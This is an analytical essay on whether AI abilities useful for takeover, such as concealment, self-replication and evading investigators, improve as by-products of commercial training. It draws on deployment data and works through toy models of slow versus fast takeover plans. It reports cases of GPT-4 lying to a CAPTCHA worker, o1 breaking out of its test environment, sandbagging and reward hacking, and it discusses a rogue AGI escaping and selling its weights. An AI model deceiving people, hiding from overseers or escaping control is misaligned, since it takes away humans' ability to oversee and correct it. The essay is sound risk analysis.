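# Takeover-relevant AI abilities that customers do not pay for

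## What counts as a takeover-relevant ability and what customers pay for

Takeover-relevant abilities are abilities that would materially help AI systems acquire resources or escape human control against people's wishes. Customers pay for many of these abilities because they have ordinary uses. A system that writes good software for a bank could also write software to attack it, and a system that sells insurance over the phone could persuade a technician to reveal a password. Other takeover-relevant abilities have no obvious market. For example, a company will pay for an AI agent that fixes bugs in its code while an engineer reviews each change, but not for an agent's ability to hide from its operator for six months.

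AI developers respond to commercial demand, which here includes both what customers pay for and what developers train their models to do for their own use. This demand gives developers a direct reason to improve bug-fixing quickly, but little reason to train a model to hide. The ability to hide could easily improve anyway, because hiding for six months takes planning, recovery from mistakes and a good memory for who can see what, and an agent may learn much of that from training on paid work.

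### Agents and how developers train them

An agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that takes many steps towards a goal with little human input. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) links agents' growing autonomy to the risk of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside effective human or automated control and regaining control is very hard or impossible. A smaller step towards loss of control is a rogue deployment, a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

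A developer first trains a model on a vast body of text, then usually applies reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This reinforces whatever raised the score, whether or not the developer intended it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) retells a case in which researchers used human feedback to train a system to grab a ball with a claw. The system learned to put the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp, and the human supervisors gave it high marks.

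Reliability training is meant to make agents finish ordinary tasks correctly more often and over longer stretches. Developers use it because even small error rates compound over a long job. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and one wrong step ruins the job, it will finish a 100-step job about 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, it will finish about 90% of the time. Real agents can notice and repair some of their errors, so their success rates are higher than this, but small gains per step still greatly increase the length of job they can handle. Researchers express that length as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

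The arithmetic is the same for any job. An agent that misses fewer steps when migrating a database might also miss fewer when copying itself to a rented server. That would be a by-product improvement, meaning a gain in one ability caused by training aimed at others.

### Ability and inclination

Whether a model can do something is separate from whether it tends to do it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) bases its testing scheme on this distinction, with one set of tests for dangerous capabilities and another for the propensity to use them harmfully. Its deliberately pessimistic rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its goals have gone wrong.

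Training can affect an agent's skills and goals independently, so its skills may carry over to a new setting even when the intended goal does not. Ngo and colleagues describe a toy game in which an agent earned reward for opening boxes and needed one key for each. During training there were more boxes than keys. When there were more keys than boxes, the agent kept collecting keys very competently, though most of them had no box to open.

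Ability and inclination are harder to separate in practice. An agent that sets up a working copy of itself on another machine (self-replication) because a tester told it to has shown ability, and if it does so unasked, it has also shown inclination. Failure is harder to interpret, because the agent may be unable to do the task or may be holding back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international expert review, notes that models can perform worse in evaluations than in other settings, which researchers call sandbagging and have observed in experiments.

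Buyers care about both what an AI can do and how it behaves. A bank that hires an agent to look for security holes wants one that can break into systems and will leave other people's systems alone. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a recent model, accordingly reports hacking ability separately from conduct. The misbehaviour that auditors drew out of the model was infrequent and aimed at completing its task rather than ensuring its own survival.

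### The lists of dangerous abilities

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew up the best-known early list of takeover-relevant abilities in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He named six "cognitive superpowers" that could help a machine far more intelligent than humans gain control: intelligence amplification (making itself smarter), strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Economic productivity means being good at paid work, so even this early list included an ability that customers pay for.

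Shevlane and colleagues' list, written for testers of real models, has nine entries: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation. Situational awareness covers a model's knowledge that it is a model and its ability to tell whether it is in training, under evaluation or in real use. Self-proliferation includes breaking out of the local environment, exploiting gaps in monitoring, earning revenue, buying cloud computing with the proceeds, running many other AI systems and smuggling out the model's own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

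They left out generally useful abilities such as browsing the internet, although these would help too. They also pointed out that a model need not have every ability on the list, because a user, hired workers or other AI systems can sometimes supply a missing one. A model may therefore be able to work around lacking an ability that has no market. For example, if it cannot open a bank account, it may only need to find a person who can.

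*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a survey of what AI safety researchers should work on, summarizes the Safety Report's list of "control-undermining capabilities". These are autonomous action and planning, evading oversight, persuasion, earning or seizing money and computing resources, cyberattacks, and AI research and development.

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also names fourteen model capabilities as potential sources of systemic risk. Developers can sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Several of the capabilities are broad, such as using tools or processing images and video. Others are more closely related to takeover, such as operating autonomously, planning over long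 horizons, evading human oversight, self-replicating, and reasoning about whether they are being evaluated. A separate list of propensities includes power-seeking, harmful resistance to goal changes, and collusion with other AI systems.

All four lists include hacking, persuasion or manipulation, planning, and some form of AI or technological research. Shorter lists for day-to-day testing overlap heavily with these four. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) at Shanghai AI Laboratory assess cyber offence, persuasion, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, reports that developers set thresholds for biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous replication and automated AI research.

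Every ability that appears on all four lists has a buyer in some form. Abilities without a buyer, such as evading an overseer or surviving an attempted shutdown, entered the lists later or fall under broader entries, and their classification varies. Shevlane and colleagues treat resistance to shutdown as a propensity, while the *Singapore Consensus* counts it among "precursor capabilities". Both are partly right, because resistance involves an inclination to stay switched on as well as the ability to succeed against competent people. Only the ability matters when asking whether training for paid work supplies it.

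### Who pays for what

Unlike those lists, the table below sorts its entries by commercial demand. An ability is unrewarded if no buyer pays for it and no developer deliberately trains it. It is penalised if the developer loses sales, trust or permission to release the model when the model displays it.

| Class | Abilities | Who rewards or punishes them | Use in a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid for | Programming; AI research; persuasion | Software firms, sales departments and AI developers pay | Building tools and successor systems; recruiting human helpers |
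| Paid for, with a harmful use | Hacking | Firms pay to have their own defences tested | Leaving a developer's network; seizing other people's computers |
| Unrewarded | Staying in operation against shutdown; obtaining resources without a legal identity; modelling hostile investigators | No established market | Surviving after people notice |
| Penalised | Covert action; deceiving the operator | Customers and developers punish both when they find them | Delaying the moment when people notice |
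| Disputed: paid for or unrewarded | Month-long unsupervised work | Buyers want long jobs done; how far they want nobody checking is less clear | Sustaining every other activity in the table |

The top row is the easy case. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, published by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues in general terms that long-term planning, situational awareness and advanced skills would all be highly valuable economically. In its software example, an agent that can do a ten-minute task is somewhat useful, and one that can do a job of several weeks or months could contribute significantly to commercial engineering. This argument is about incentives and includes no sales figures. It also does not establish whether customers would let an agent work for a month without checking on it, so month-long unsupervised work has its own row.

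Hacking is a separate class because paid and harmful hacking use the same skills. The *Beam Model Technical Report* calls reverse engineering and penetration testing (breaking into a system to find its weaknesses, usually at the owner's request) dual-use activities. One set of its tests covers the stages of an attack, which are reconnaissance, finding a vulnerability, writing code to exploit it, and acting once inside. A hired tester can go through the same stages. Models have improved quickly. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, models complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025 the Institute tested the first model that could complete tasks normally requiring more than ten years of human experience.

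The unrewarded class is the most open to challenge, because each ability in it resembles one that customers do pay for. Customers pay for software that keeps running when a server crashes, but not when its owner wants it off. An agent working for a company spends money and rents computers every day, but it uses the company's bank account and the company's signature on the contract. Firms also hire security testers to slip past their own guards, which comes close to modelling a hostile investigator, although the tester's work ends with the contract and the investigator knows about the arrangement.

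The phrase "no established market" needs a qualification, because some people will build highly autonomous agents out of curiosity or for profit. The *Singapore Consensus* cites two projects, Conway and Moltbook, as demonstrations that existing agents can achieve a high degree of autonomy, even earning money through cryptocurrency transfers to keep themselves running. The budgets for such agents are far smaller than those for coding agents.

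The separate parts of Shevlane and colleagues' self-proliferation bundle give the same impression. Renting cloud servers and managing many AI systems at once are ordinary technical work, and commercial agents are meant to earn revenue. Customers don't pay for an AI to do these things without an employer and against opposition, which may be the hardest part. But the claim that "self-replication is unrewarded" covers a good deal of work that somebody already pays for.

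Deception needs similar care, because it matters who is deceived. 80,000 Hours and Ngo and colleagues both describe a test in early 2023 in which a pre-release version of GPT-4 needed a human to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When a hired worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. The lie helped with the task, and a customer without scruples might even have been pleased with it. But a customer would object to being lied to, so only deceiving the operator goes firmly into the penalised class.

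The market gives at least a rough picture of what such conduct costs developers. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, agents can be unreliable, take harmful actions and be hijacked by fraudsters, and ensuring their safety and security has become a key bottleneck to adoption. Release rules add another cost. METR reports that developers' policies prescribe tighter security and limits on deployment when a model approaches a capability threshold. This makes the table somewhat less clear-cut. Autonomous replication, which nobody buys, can trigger those measures, but so can hacking, which people do buy, so an ability that earns a developer money can also add to its costs.

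### Three senses of "not rewarded"

A person who calls an ability unrewarded may mean that no customer pays for it, that it has no training signal, or that developers train against it. These meanings lead to different forecasts.

An ability has **no buyer** when nobody will spend money to get it. Developers are likely to devote few training tasks to such an ability, measure it little, and improve it more slowly than abilities with a market. It could still improve, however. Shevlane and colleagues warn that developers could train models with skills in deception or cyber-offence without actively seeking them, and the lack of a market does not prevent this.

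An ability has **no training signal** if no attempt's score ever depends on it. This is a stronger condition than having no buyers, though either can hold without the other. For example, hardly any customer orders a model that knows it is a model, yet Ngo and colleagues argue that self-knowledge would raise scores on many ordinary training tasks. They reason that a model answers questions with better-judged confidence if it can tell what it knows, and follows requests better if it can anticipate the usual failures of systems like itself.

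A six-month project is the opposite case. Many companies might want an agent that could run one, but each copy of the model would produce only two scores a year, and RL needs a great many. Developers can shorten the project or score it in stages, but they may then train a slightly different ability. An ability with no training signal at all can improve only if something the model learned from text or other tasks carries over. The results would probably be uneven, and better for abilities that resemble paid work.

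A behaviour is **trained against** when attempts that show it get low scores. Those scores discourage the behaviour that scorers can see, which may not reduce the behaviour overall. As Ngo and colleagues write, "Penalizing misbehavior rewards subtle misbehavior." If a supervisor sees fewer lies after a round of penalties, the model may be more honest, or it may have learned which lies go unnoticed. Ngo and colleagues cite digital organisms that evolved to recognise when they were being evaluated, stopped the unwanted behaviour, and resumed it afterwards. They also cite later experiments in which more training on human feedback made language models better at convincing people that false answers were correct. These cases don't prove that penalties generally produce concealment, but they show that a fall in detected misconduct is poor evidence that the ability has declined.

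Penalties from customers have the same weakness. A buyer can punish covert action only after finding out about it, so the penalties fall mainly on agents that are bad at acting covertly. The Safety Report notes that private firms have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace, and that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties. If an agent did its paid work well but secretly took computing time from a stranger's server, its developer would lose no sales until somebody noticed.

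## Arguments for and against improvement as a by-product

Researchers were arguing about whether takeover-relevant abilities would improve as a by-product before anyone had capable agents to test, so both sides reasoned mainly from how training works and what an economy full of AI would need.

### What varied training could teach

In *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), Ajeya Cotra imagines a company called Magma that trains a single model, Alex, to do everything a scientist could do at a desk with a computer. Alex first learns to predict text and video, and then to imitate how people use computers. Magma then trains it with RL on tasks that range from maths puzzles and strategy games to writing software and giving business advice. People judge much of Alex's work, and automatic measures such as game scores are used for the rest.

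Cotra expects this training to produce general skills, and she bases this on language models. A model that only had to predict newspaper wedding announcements could memorise them, and one that only had to predict many kinds of text fairly well could rely on rough statistics. Neither method is enough to predict many kinds of text very accurately, so a model that must do that does better by learning how physical objects behave and what people tend to want. It can then use that knowledge in situations its training never covered.

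Cotra's *Appendices* makes the same argument about planning. A model can handle a narrow set of tasks with rules of thumb that worked before, but when the tasks keep changing, it does better by working out a new way to get a high score each time. Varied training therefore makes it plan better and more often. Magma would want this to automate research, but a model that can plan a research project in an unfamiliar field might also be able to plan its own escape.

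The story is limited as evidence because Cotra assumes, without defending the assumption, that this kind of training will scale up to models capable of frontier research. She also expects Magma to include many tasks designed to promote long-range planning, so the company deliberately trains Alex's planning ability, and only the ability to apply it to escape or concealment is a by-product. Her main forecast has slower progress and more specialised models than this scenario.

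A more modest argument, which does not assume an all-purpose scientist, is that many abilities customers do not pay for rely on some of the same skills as those they do pay for. For example, an agent that deals with a factory's suppliers has to plan weeks ahead, notice and fix missing orders, and work out what each supplier knows and wants. If training improves these skills, an agent can also use them to hide from an investigator.

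Training could give a model direct practice at anticipating its overseers. Human graders have biases and gaps in their knowledge, and a model that can predict these will sometimes get higher scores. Cotra compares Alex to an English student who knows how the professor's politics affect the marking, or a lawyer who knows that drinking with colleagues affects who makes partner. As with self-knowledge, ordinary grading rewards this skill even if no customer asks for it.

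Still, a grader, unlike an investigator, usually isn't looking for the model and doesn't change methods because the model did well last time. The factory's agent can also ask its employer to call the bank if a payment is blocked, and it soon learns whether a supplier has accepted an offer. A hiding agent has no employer to ask and may not learn that it has been found until its servers are shut down. Better planning would help it with some of these problems, but whether it gets away might depend on skills that paid work doesn't exercise.

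### Whether bounded services would be enough

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) doubted that developers would have much reason to build anything like Alex. He describes a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems each do a bounded task and together cover every task, including developing new services. Buyers want a car driven or a theorem proved, and no single service needs every skill. An all-purpose agent that pursues its own open-ended goals would therefore add risk without giving buyers anything they couldn't get from services. Drexler expects curiosity and old ambitions to encourage some people to build such agents anyway, but he thinks military and economic competition don't by themselves require them.

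He also finds it implausible, on technical grounds, that training a single system through RL is the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving. Even a driving system could benefit from separately trained parts. Children rarely chase balls into the road, so a system that learned only from driving might handle this badly, and a component that had learned about children in playgrounds could help. On this view, developers would combine specialised parts, and a translation service could improve for years without getting better at hiding.

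Drexler sees little demand for unsupervised strategic decisions either. People may have to hand over control when decisions must be made very quickly, as in missile defence or financial trading. But they have time to think about long-term strategy, and an AI that can make excellent decisions can instead give them excellent options to choose from. If so, the market for AI that works unchecked for a month would remain small, at least for important decisions.

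Others think competition will favour agents. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, had already argued against confining AI to giving information while people approve and carry out every action, because agents would be better at acting and so have an economic advantage. This only partly answers Drexler, whose services include agents with bounded tasks. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI companies make their models more agent-like because users want it, and that training for effectiveness pushes models that way even without that demand. Its example is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Military AI may be another exception. *Drexler on AI Risk*, a review of Drexler's report, calls it especially risky because of the strong incentive to get ahead of the competition.

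In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo agreed with Drexler that AI services would become superhuman in many ways before any single superhuman AI existed. But he expected the services to converge towards something like a single goal-directed agent, and thought that Drexler's model might fit the early stage of AI development better than the dangerous stage.

Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but he later acknowledged in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years* that a single language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He thought this significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that general systems would be needlessly complex. He also thought that general agents might be easier to develop than he had believed and that people would probably build them. He still saw an economy of services,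 in which developers adapt general models to particular jobs.

This concession weakens the case against by-product improvement more than it weakens Drexler's account of the market. Customers may each buy a narrow service, as he predicted, while one underlying model supplies them all. Training that model to negotiate for one customer may then change how it behaves for every other customer and how well it could deceive an investigator. How far abilities carry over depends more on the range of tasks in training than on the range that any one customer buys.

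### How far long-term planning would help

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman raise a different objection. They accept that AI will surpass people at much technical work, including software engineering and hacking. But they doubt that it would have a comparable advantage in long-term planning, because the world becomes less predictable the further ahead anyone looks, until even the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. They therefore expect an "AI engineer" to be much more useful than an "AI CEO".

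Barak and Edelman support this with test scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored about 1.2 above, although the executives earned three times as much. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%. But these are differences among people with similar brains and working hours, so they are weak evidence about a system that could run day and night in thousands of copies.

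Barak and Edelman also argue that long tasks provide a poor training signal. If an agent gets a score only at the end of a long task, and each step might lead to a dead end, the chance of a useful score falls exponentially with the number of steps. Chess programs can cope because the rules allow few moves and the program can return to an earlier position to try another, but a company cannot go back a year to try a different decision. Barak and Edelman therefore expect developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives.

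This applies most strongly when the only score comes at the end. Developers can score a long job in stages, as with the six-month project, and an agent that can notice and undo mistakes will reach fewer dead ends. The essay was also written when RL had had, in its words, "very limited success outside specific realms such as games or low-complexity settings". Developers now routinely use RL to train agents.

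One reader of the essay also objected that an AI would need only one long-term strategy that gave it a significant advantage, so a sceptic has to rule out every such strategy. Another reader rejected the distinction between engineers with short-term goals and leaders with long-term ones. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined how one might prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, before it was clear that the outline would be useful, and Grigori Perelman later turned it into a proof. Good software engineers also plan ahead, while many companies focus mostly on the next quarter.

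The second objection matters for abilities that customers don't pay for, because staying in operation for six months may be more like engineering than grand strategy. An escaped agent would have to keep paying for servers, watch for signs that someone was looking for it, and move when it saw them. It could do all this without predicting events half a year ahead. Unpredictability would interfere more with planning a war or an election campaign than with solving practical problems as they arise. It would also hinder investigators, who can't predict far ahead either.

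Barak and Edelman claim that an AI with long-term plans would have no decisive advantage over people who use AI with short-term goals. They don't claim that long-term planning is impossible for an AI. Their argument is about who would win a contest, and it is compatible with steady improvement in abilities that customers don't pay for.

Barak and Edelman also argue that a model trained on short tasks is unlikely to acquire long-term goals. For example, a long string of "blah" is easy to predict after the first few, yet GPT-3 doesn't fill its answers with "blah" to make its later predictions easier, because its training rewarded each prediction of human-written text separately. Even if this holds for more advanced agents, a model with no long-term goals of its own might still carry out a long plan that somebody gave it.

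### Weaknesses outside the scored tasks

Some sceptics accept that RL makes agents much better at the tasks it scores, but doubt that the gains spread. On this view, training on text gives a language model broad but moderate abilities, and RL with checkable scores then gives it much stronger abilities in the areas its tasks cover, such as coding and mathematics. On unfamiliar problems, the model has only its moderate abilities to use. Each gap remains until the developer notices it and adds training tasks to fill it. Developers have little reason to write tasks on evading investigators, so that gap could last a long time.

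Uneven abilities could also spoil a takeover attempt. Agents trained on visible success sometimes produce work that looks finished but isn't, and sceptics see no reason why a takeover plan would not suffer from the same sloppiness. Equipping an army, for example, involves buying parts from suppliers who may cheat, and the quality of those parts can be hard to judge. Agents that cared mostly about looking successful could end up with a large stock of useless parts.

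The reply is that an agent may do sloppy work either because it can't do better or because it is only aiming for a good score. In the second case, the sloppiness could disappear once the agent had a reason to care about the result. Those who worry about takeover also have more capable systems in mind, ones that could run all the factories and research behind a modern army. Such a system would have to be good at many kinds of difficult work, and an army that doesn't function is easy to spot. Sceptics can answer that this takes the difficult part for granted, because many decisions along the way are hard to check even if the final product is not.

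Developers might also automate the search for gaps in models' abilities. If models learn to design their own training tasks, they could fill those gaps faster than people can now. Someone would still have to choose which gaps to fill, and commercial demand would influence that choice.

The sceptics seem right that improvement does not carry over fully, but they give no reason to think it does not carry over at all. Even on their account, better training on text raises the lower level of skill, and tasks that closely resemble scored ones should benefit from RL. The unpaid abilities will therefore probably improve unevenly. Self-replication is largely ordinary technical work, and success is easy to check. Concealment is less like paid work, and an agent may never find out how close it came to being caught. Concealment should therefore improve later than self-replication, unless developers train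 specifically against self-replication.

### What investors would fund first

If abilities that customers do not pay for do improve as a by-product, it would matter a great deal what else exists by the time they become dangerous. Mark Xu's *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, which draws on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, addresses this by looking at investment. It begins with a simple story in which a company called Alpha spends a trillion dollars to train Alice, an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most things people can do. Alice escapes onto the internet, avoids the cost of safety precautions and outcompetes Alpha.

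Xu objects that Alpha would start with 100 to 1,000,000 times Alice's resources. He compares Alice to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million. Even if the employee's money doubled relative to the fund's every year, closing the 10,000-fold gap would take about 13 years. But an employee who knows the fund's trading strategies has something much more valuable than the cash. Similarly, Alice consists of the weights that Alpha spent a trillion dollars to produce, and could try to sell them to a competitor.

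Xu estimates the price by assuming that a monopoly on the model would be worth one to three times its training cost, that competition would halve the profits, and that the buyer would win 10% to 50% of the market. Multiplying these figures gives $50 billion to $750 billion. (Xu's upper figure is $1.5 trillion, which seems to leave out the halving.) The estimate is speculative, but it shows how an AI's commercial value could become a resource for the AI itself.

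Xu quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano's argument about timing. If a developer can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, someone could almost certainly have profited by spending half as much six months earlier on a weaker AI that could still transform the world. If investors see this coming, they will bid up computer prices and researchers' pay until a powerful model might return three times its cost, but not thirty. A system able to take over would then arrive in a world that already had somewhat weaker, very profitable systems.

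The argument implies that a weaker, profitable system would come before one capable of takeover, but not that abilities would develop in any particular order. The weaker system might already be good at concealment, if that came with its commercial skills, and still lack something else that a takeover requires. Investors pay for profits, so their spending gives little indication of how good a model has become at things that earn no profit. The argument does suggest that defenders would have access to strong AI before they faced a system capable of takeover, and that rapid commercial growth would give some warning.

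Christiano gives six months as an example, and the real interval could be longer or shorter. The argument also depends on investors predicting well and on abilities growing fairly smoothly with spending. If a cheap round of extra training added the last ability needed for takeover, defenders might have little time to use the weaker systems.

### A toy model of the gap and the threshold

The arguments so far mix the question of how far abilities customers don't pay for will lag behind those they do with the question of whether the unpaid abilities will become good enough to be dangerous. A toy model, with numbers made up for illustration, helps separate the two questions.

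Ability = starting level + (carry-over share × general progress) + specific training

The carry-over share is the fraction of general progress that benefits a particular ability. Suppose a paid and an unpaid ability both start at 50 points, and general progress is 10 points a year. The paid ability has a carry-over share of 1 and gains another 3 points a year from specific training. The unpaid ability has a carry-over share of 0.6 and gets no specific training.

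After two years, the paid ability is at 50 + (1 × 20) + 6 = 76, and the unpaid one is at 50 + (0.6 × 20) = 62. The gap has grown from zero to 14 points. But if the unpaid ability becomes dangerous at 60, it reached that threshold after 20 months. The table below gives the results for other carry-over shares.

| Carry-over share of unpaid ability | Level after two years | Gap behind paid ability | Time to reach 60 |
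|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 62 | 14 | 1 year 8 months |
| 0.3 | 56 | 20 | 3 years 4 months |
| 0.1 | 52 | 24 | 10 years |
| 0 | 50 | 26 | Never |

The gap widens in every row, yet the unpaid ability reaches the threshold in all but the last. So even if agents' concealment falls further behind their coding, it won't necessarily stay harmless. Whether an unpaid ability reaches the threshold depends on its starting level and the carry-over share, which researchers can try to estimate from correlations between test scores and from training experiments.

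Training against an ability would subtract from its yearly gain in the model. If it subtracted 4 points a year, an unpaid ability with a carry-over share of 0.6 would gain 2 points a year instead of 6 and take five years to reach 60. This assumes that the training weakens the ability. If the training only teaches the AI when not to show the ability, the ability keeps rising by 6 points a year while test scores understate it.

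A fixed threshold is also an assumption. Drexler gives reasons to doubt it, as do Barak and Edelman. All three expect people to have powerful AI on their side, and Drexler argues that Bostrom's "superpowers" don't exist in a world where no agent is radically more capable than everyone else. If better defences raise the threshold by 3 points a year, the unpaid ability in the original example takes 3 years and 4 months to reach it. If the threshold rises by 6 points a year or more, the unpaid ability never reaches it. If the threshold rises by 13 points a year, as fast as the paid ability, the gap between the paid and unpaid abilities becomes decisive.

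Which version fits depends on the ability. Copying a model to a rented server is mostly a technical job, and its difficulty may not change much from year to year. Hiding from investigators gets harder as they adopt better tools.

### Whether takeover needs every ability

The toy model has one unpaid ability, whereas a takeover would draw on many abilities, and a system could be very good at some and poor at others. If the plan needs all of them, the worst one limits the result. For example, suppose a plan has four stages and fails if any stage fails. An agent succeeds 80% of the time at each of the first three stages, using skills it has learned from paid work, and 30% of the time at the fourth, evading investigators. The plan works about 15% of the time. If the agent improves to 99% on each of the first three stages, the plan works about 29% of the time, and further progress on those stages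 cannot raise that above 30%.

However, an AI may be able to make up for some of its weaknesses. Shevlane and colleagues point out that people or other AI systems can supply a missing ability. Xu's Alice, a rogue AGI, is an example. It may be bad at earning money without a legal identity, but it can offer a buyer model weights worth billions. The sale would still be difficult. Xu notes that legal enforcement and distrust of Alice could both reduce what the buyer would gain. Alice would also need somewhere to keep the money and a way to stop the buyer from taking the weights without paying.

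Skill at AI research might let a system train itself in other abilities it lacks. However, Barak and Edelman point out that if AI improves mainly through more computing power, self-improvement depends more on acquiring resources than on clever research. Research skill would then not make up for being bad at obtaining computers, because the system would need the computers before it could train itself.

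Large numbers of AIs could also compensate for a lack of skill. Holden Karnofsky, a colleague of Cotra's, argued that human-level AIs could defeat humanity if there were hundreds of millions of them. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* examines this argument and tentatively concludes that it leaves out the likely geopolitical situation and the messiness of real events. Another difficulty is that copies of the same model share the same blind spots, so if one agent can't tell when someone has noticed it, a million copies can't either. More agents also leave more traces for investigators to find.

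Whether an AI system's weakness in one ability matters depends on the takeover plan. A plan often fails if any ability it requires is too weak, but the system needs only one plan that avoids its weaknesses. A slow takeover would require months of concealment and unsupervised work. A fast one might rely on hacking and planning, and be over before concealment mattered much.

In the toy model, suppose the slow plan needs the unpaid ability at a level of 60, and the fast plan needs only the paid ability, at a level of 85. With a carry-over share of 0.6, the slow plan becomes feasible after 20 months and the fast one after about 32. With a share of 0.1, the slow plan takes ten years to become feasible, but the fast one still takes about 32 months because it doesn't depend on carry-over.

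Nobody knows whether such a plan could work. Defenders can buy the same paid abilities, so each improvement in hacking could also strengthen the defences that a fast attack would have to overcome. A slow plan might avoid those defences for as long as it went unnoticed, so concealment becomes more valuable to an AI as defenders get better at everything else.

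## What deployment data say customers reward

A slow takeover would need agents that work unsupervised for months, and people disagree about whether anyone pays for such work. 80,000 Hours expects longer jobs to be worth more, while Drexler expects people to keep the important decisions for themselves. Data on how companies use agents can test both predictions, at least for the agents on sale so far.

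### How long agents work before a person steps in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with the company's Claude models, including some in its coding agent, Claude Code. For Claude Code, Anthropic measured how long each "turn" lasted, from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the longest turns and the way people supervised changed a good deal.

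| Measure | Earlier, or newer users | Later, or experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Length that one turn in a thousand exceeded | Under 25 minutes (late September 2025) | Over 45 minutes (early January 2026) |
| Human interventions per session, Anthropic staff only | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) |
| Sessions in which the user let Claude act without approving each step | About 20% (users with under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (users with about 750 sessions) |
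| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (users with about 10 sessions) | About 9% (experienced users) |

Experienced users approve fewer actions in advance but interrupt the agent more often. They seem to watch it and step in when something goes wrong, so someone may still be watching an agent that needs no approvals. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

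The longest turns grew smoothly, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause, and that models can already handle more autonomy than people give them. It compares the 45-minute turns with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people nearly five hours, but warns that the two figures measure different things. That success rate is also too low for many jobs. Anthropic's Economic Index report found that Claude's success rate in real use falls as tasks get longer, so users have good reason to check on long jobs.

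The Claude Code figures probably miss some of the longest runs because they cover interactive sessions, in which a person starts the work and can respond, but not agents that run on a schedule. Anthropic's other source is its API, through which customers' own software uses Claude. This source covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic cannot link separate requests into sessions, so it cannot tell how long these customers' agents run.

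Anthropic examined a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions by an agent, such as running a program). About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Claude made these classifications and sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the true shares may be lower. Some of the most autonomous uses were routine, such as checking at intervals that a computer system was working properly. Others involved trading cryptocurrency for profit, although Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real.

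This suggests that some customers already pay for agents that run indefinitely, but mostly for simple, low-stakes work. Running the same health check every hour for a month takes much less skill than pursuing one difficult goal for that long.

A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. This is strong evidence of demand for coding agents, but it doesn't show how long people let them work unsupervised.

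### Why companies keep agents on a short leash

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners who build agents for companies, focusing on 86 systems in full or pilot use, and also conducted 20 case studies. Of the deployed systems, 68% took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% took fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 case studies, the team had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sealed-off environment with strict automatic checks.

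The teams chose these limits to make their agents more reliable, even though the limits also made them less capable. In the survey, 66% could wait minutes or longer for a response, and some of the interviewed teams ran jobs overnight. These buyers seem willing to let an agent work unattended if they can trust the results.

*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) attributes these limits to models being too unreliable for long autonomous work, while Pan and colleagues think that regular human checks could last as a deliberate design principle. If unreliability is the obstacle, better models should increase demand for longer runs, but demand could level off however good the models become if companies want control for its own sake.

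The survey gives more support to the first explanation. Core technical performance, which includes reliability, was the top priority in developing agents for 38% of practitioners, while governance was the top priority for only 3%. But the study ran from April to November 2025, when several of the interviewed teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. Practitioners struggling with unreliable agents may not have known how much control they would want over reliable ones. Pan and colleagues also found many participants through their own professional networks, and they present the results as evidence of how teams work rather than as fixed estimates for the whole industry.

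These companies did little training of their own. Fourteen of the 20 teams used off-the-shelf models, and only one reported using a model trained with RL for its purpose. Customers therefore influence what agents can do mainly through the developers they pay. A bank that buys a five-step agent may be using a model its developer trained to work for hours.

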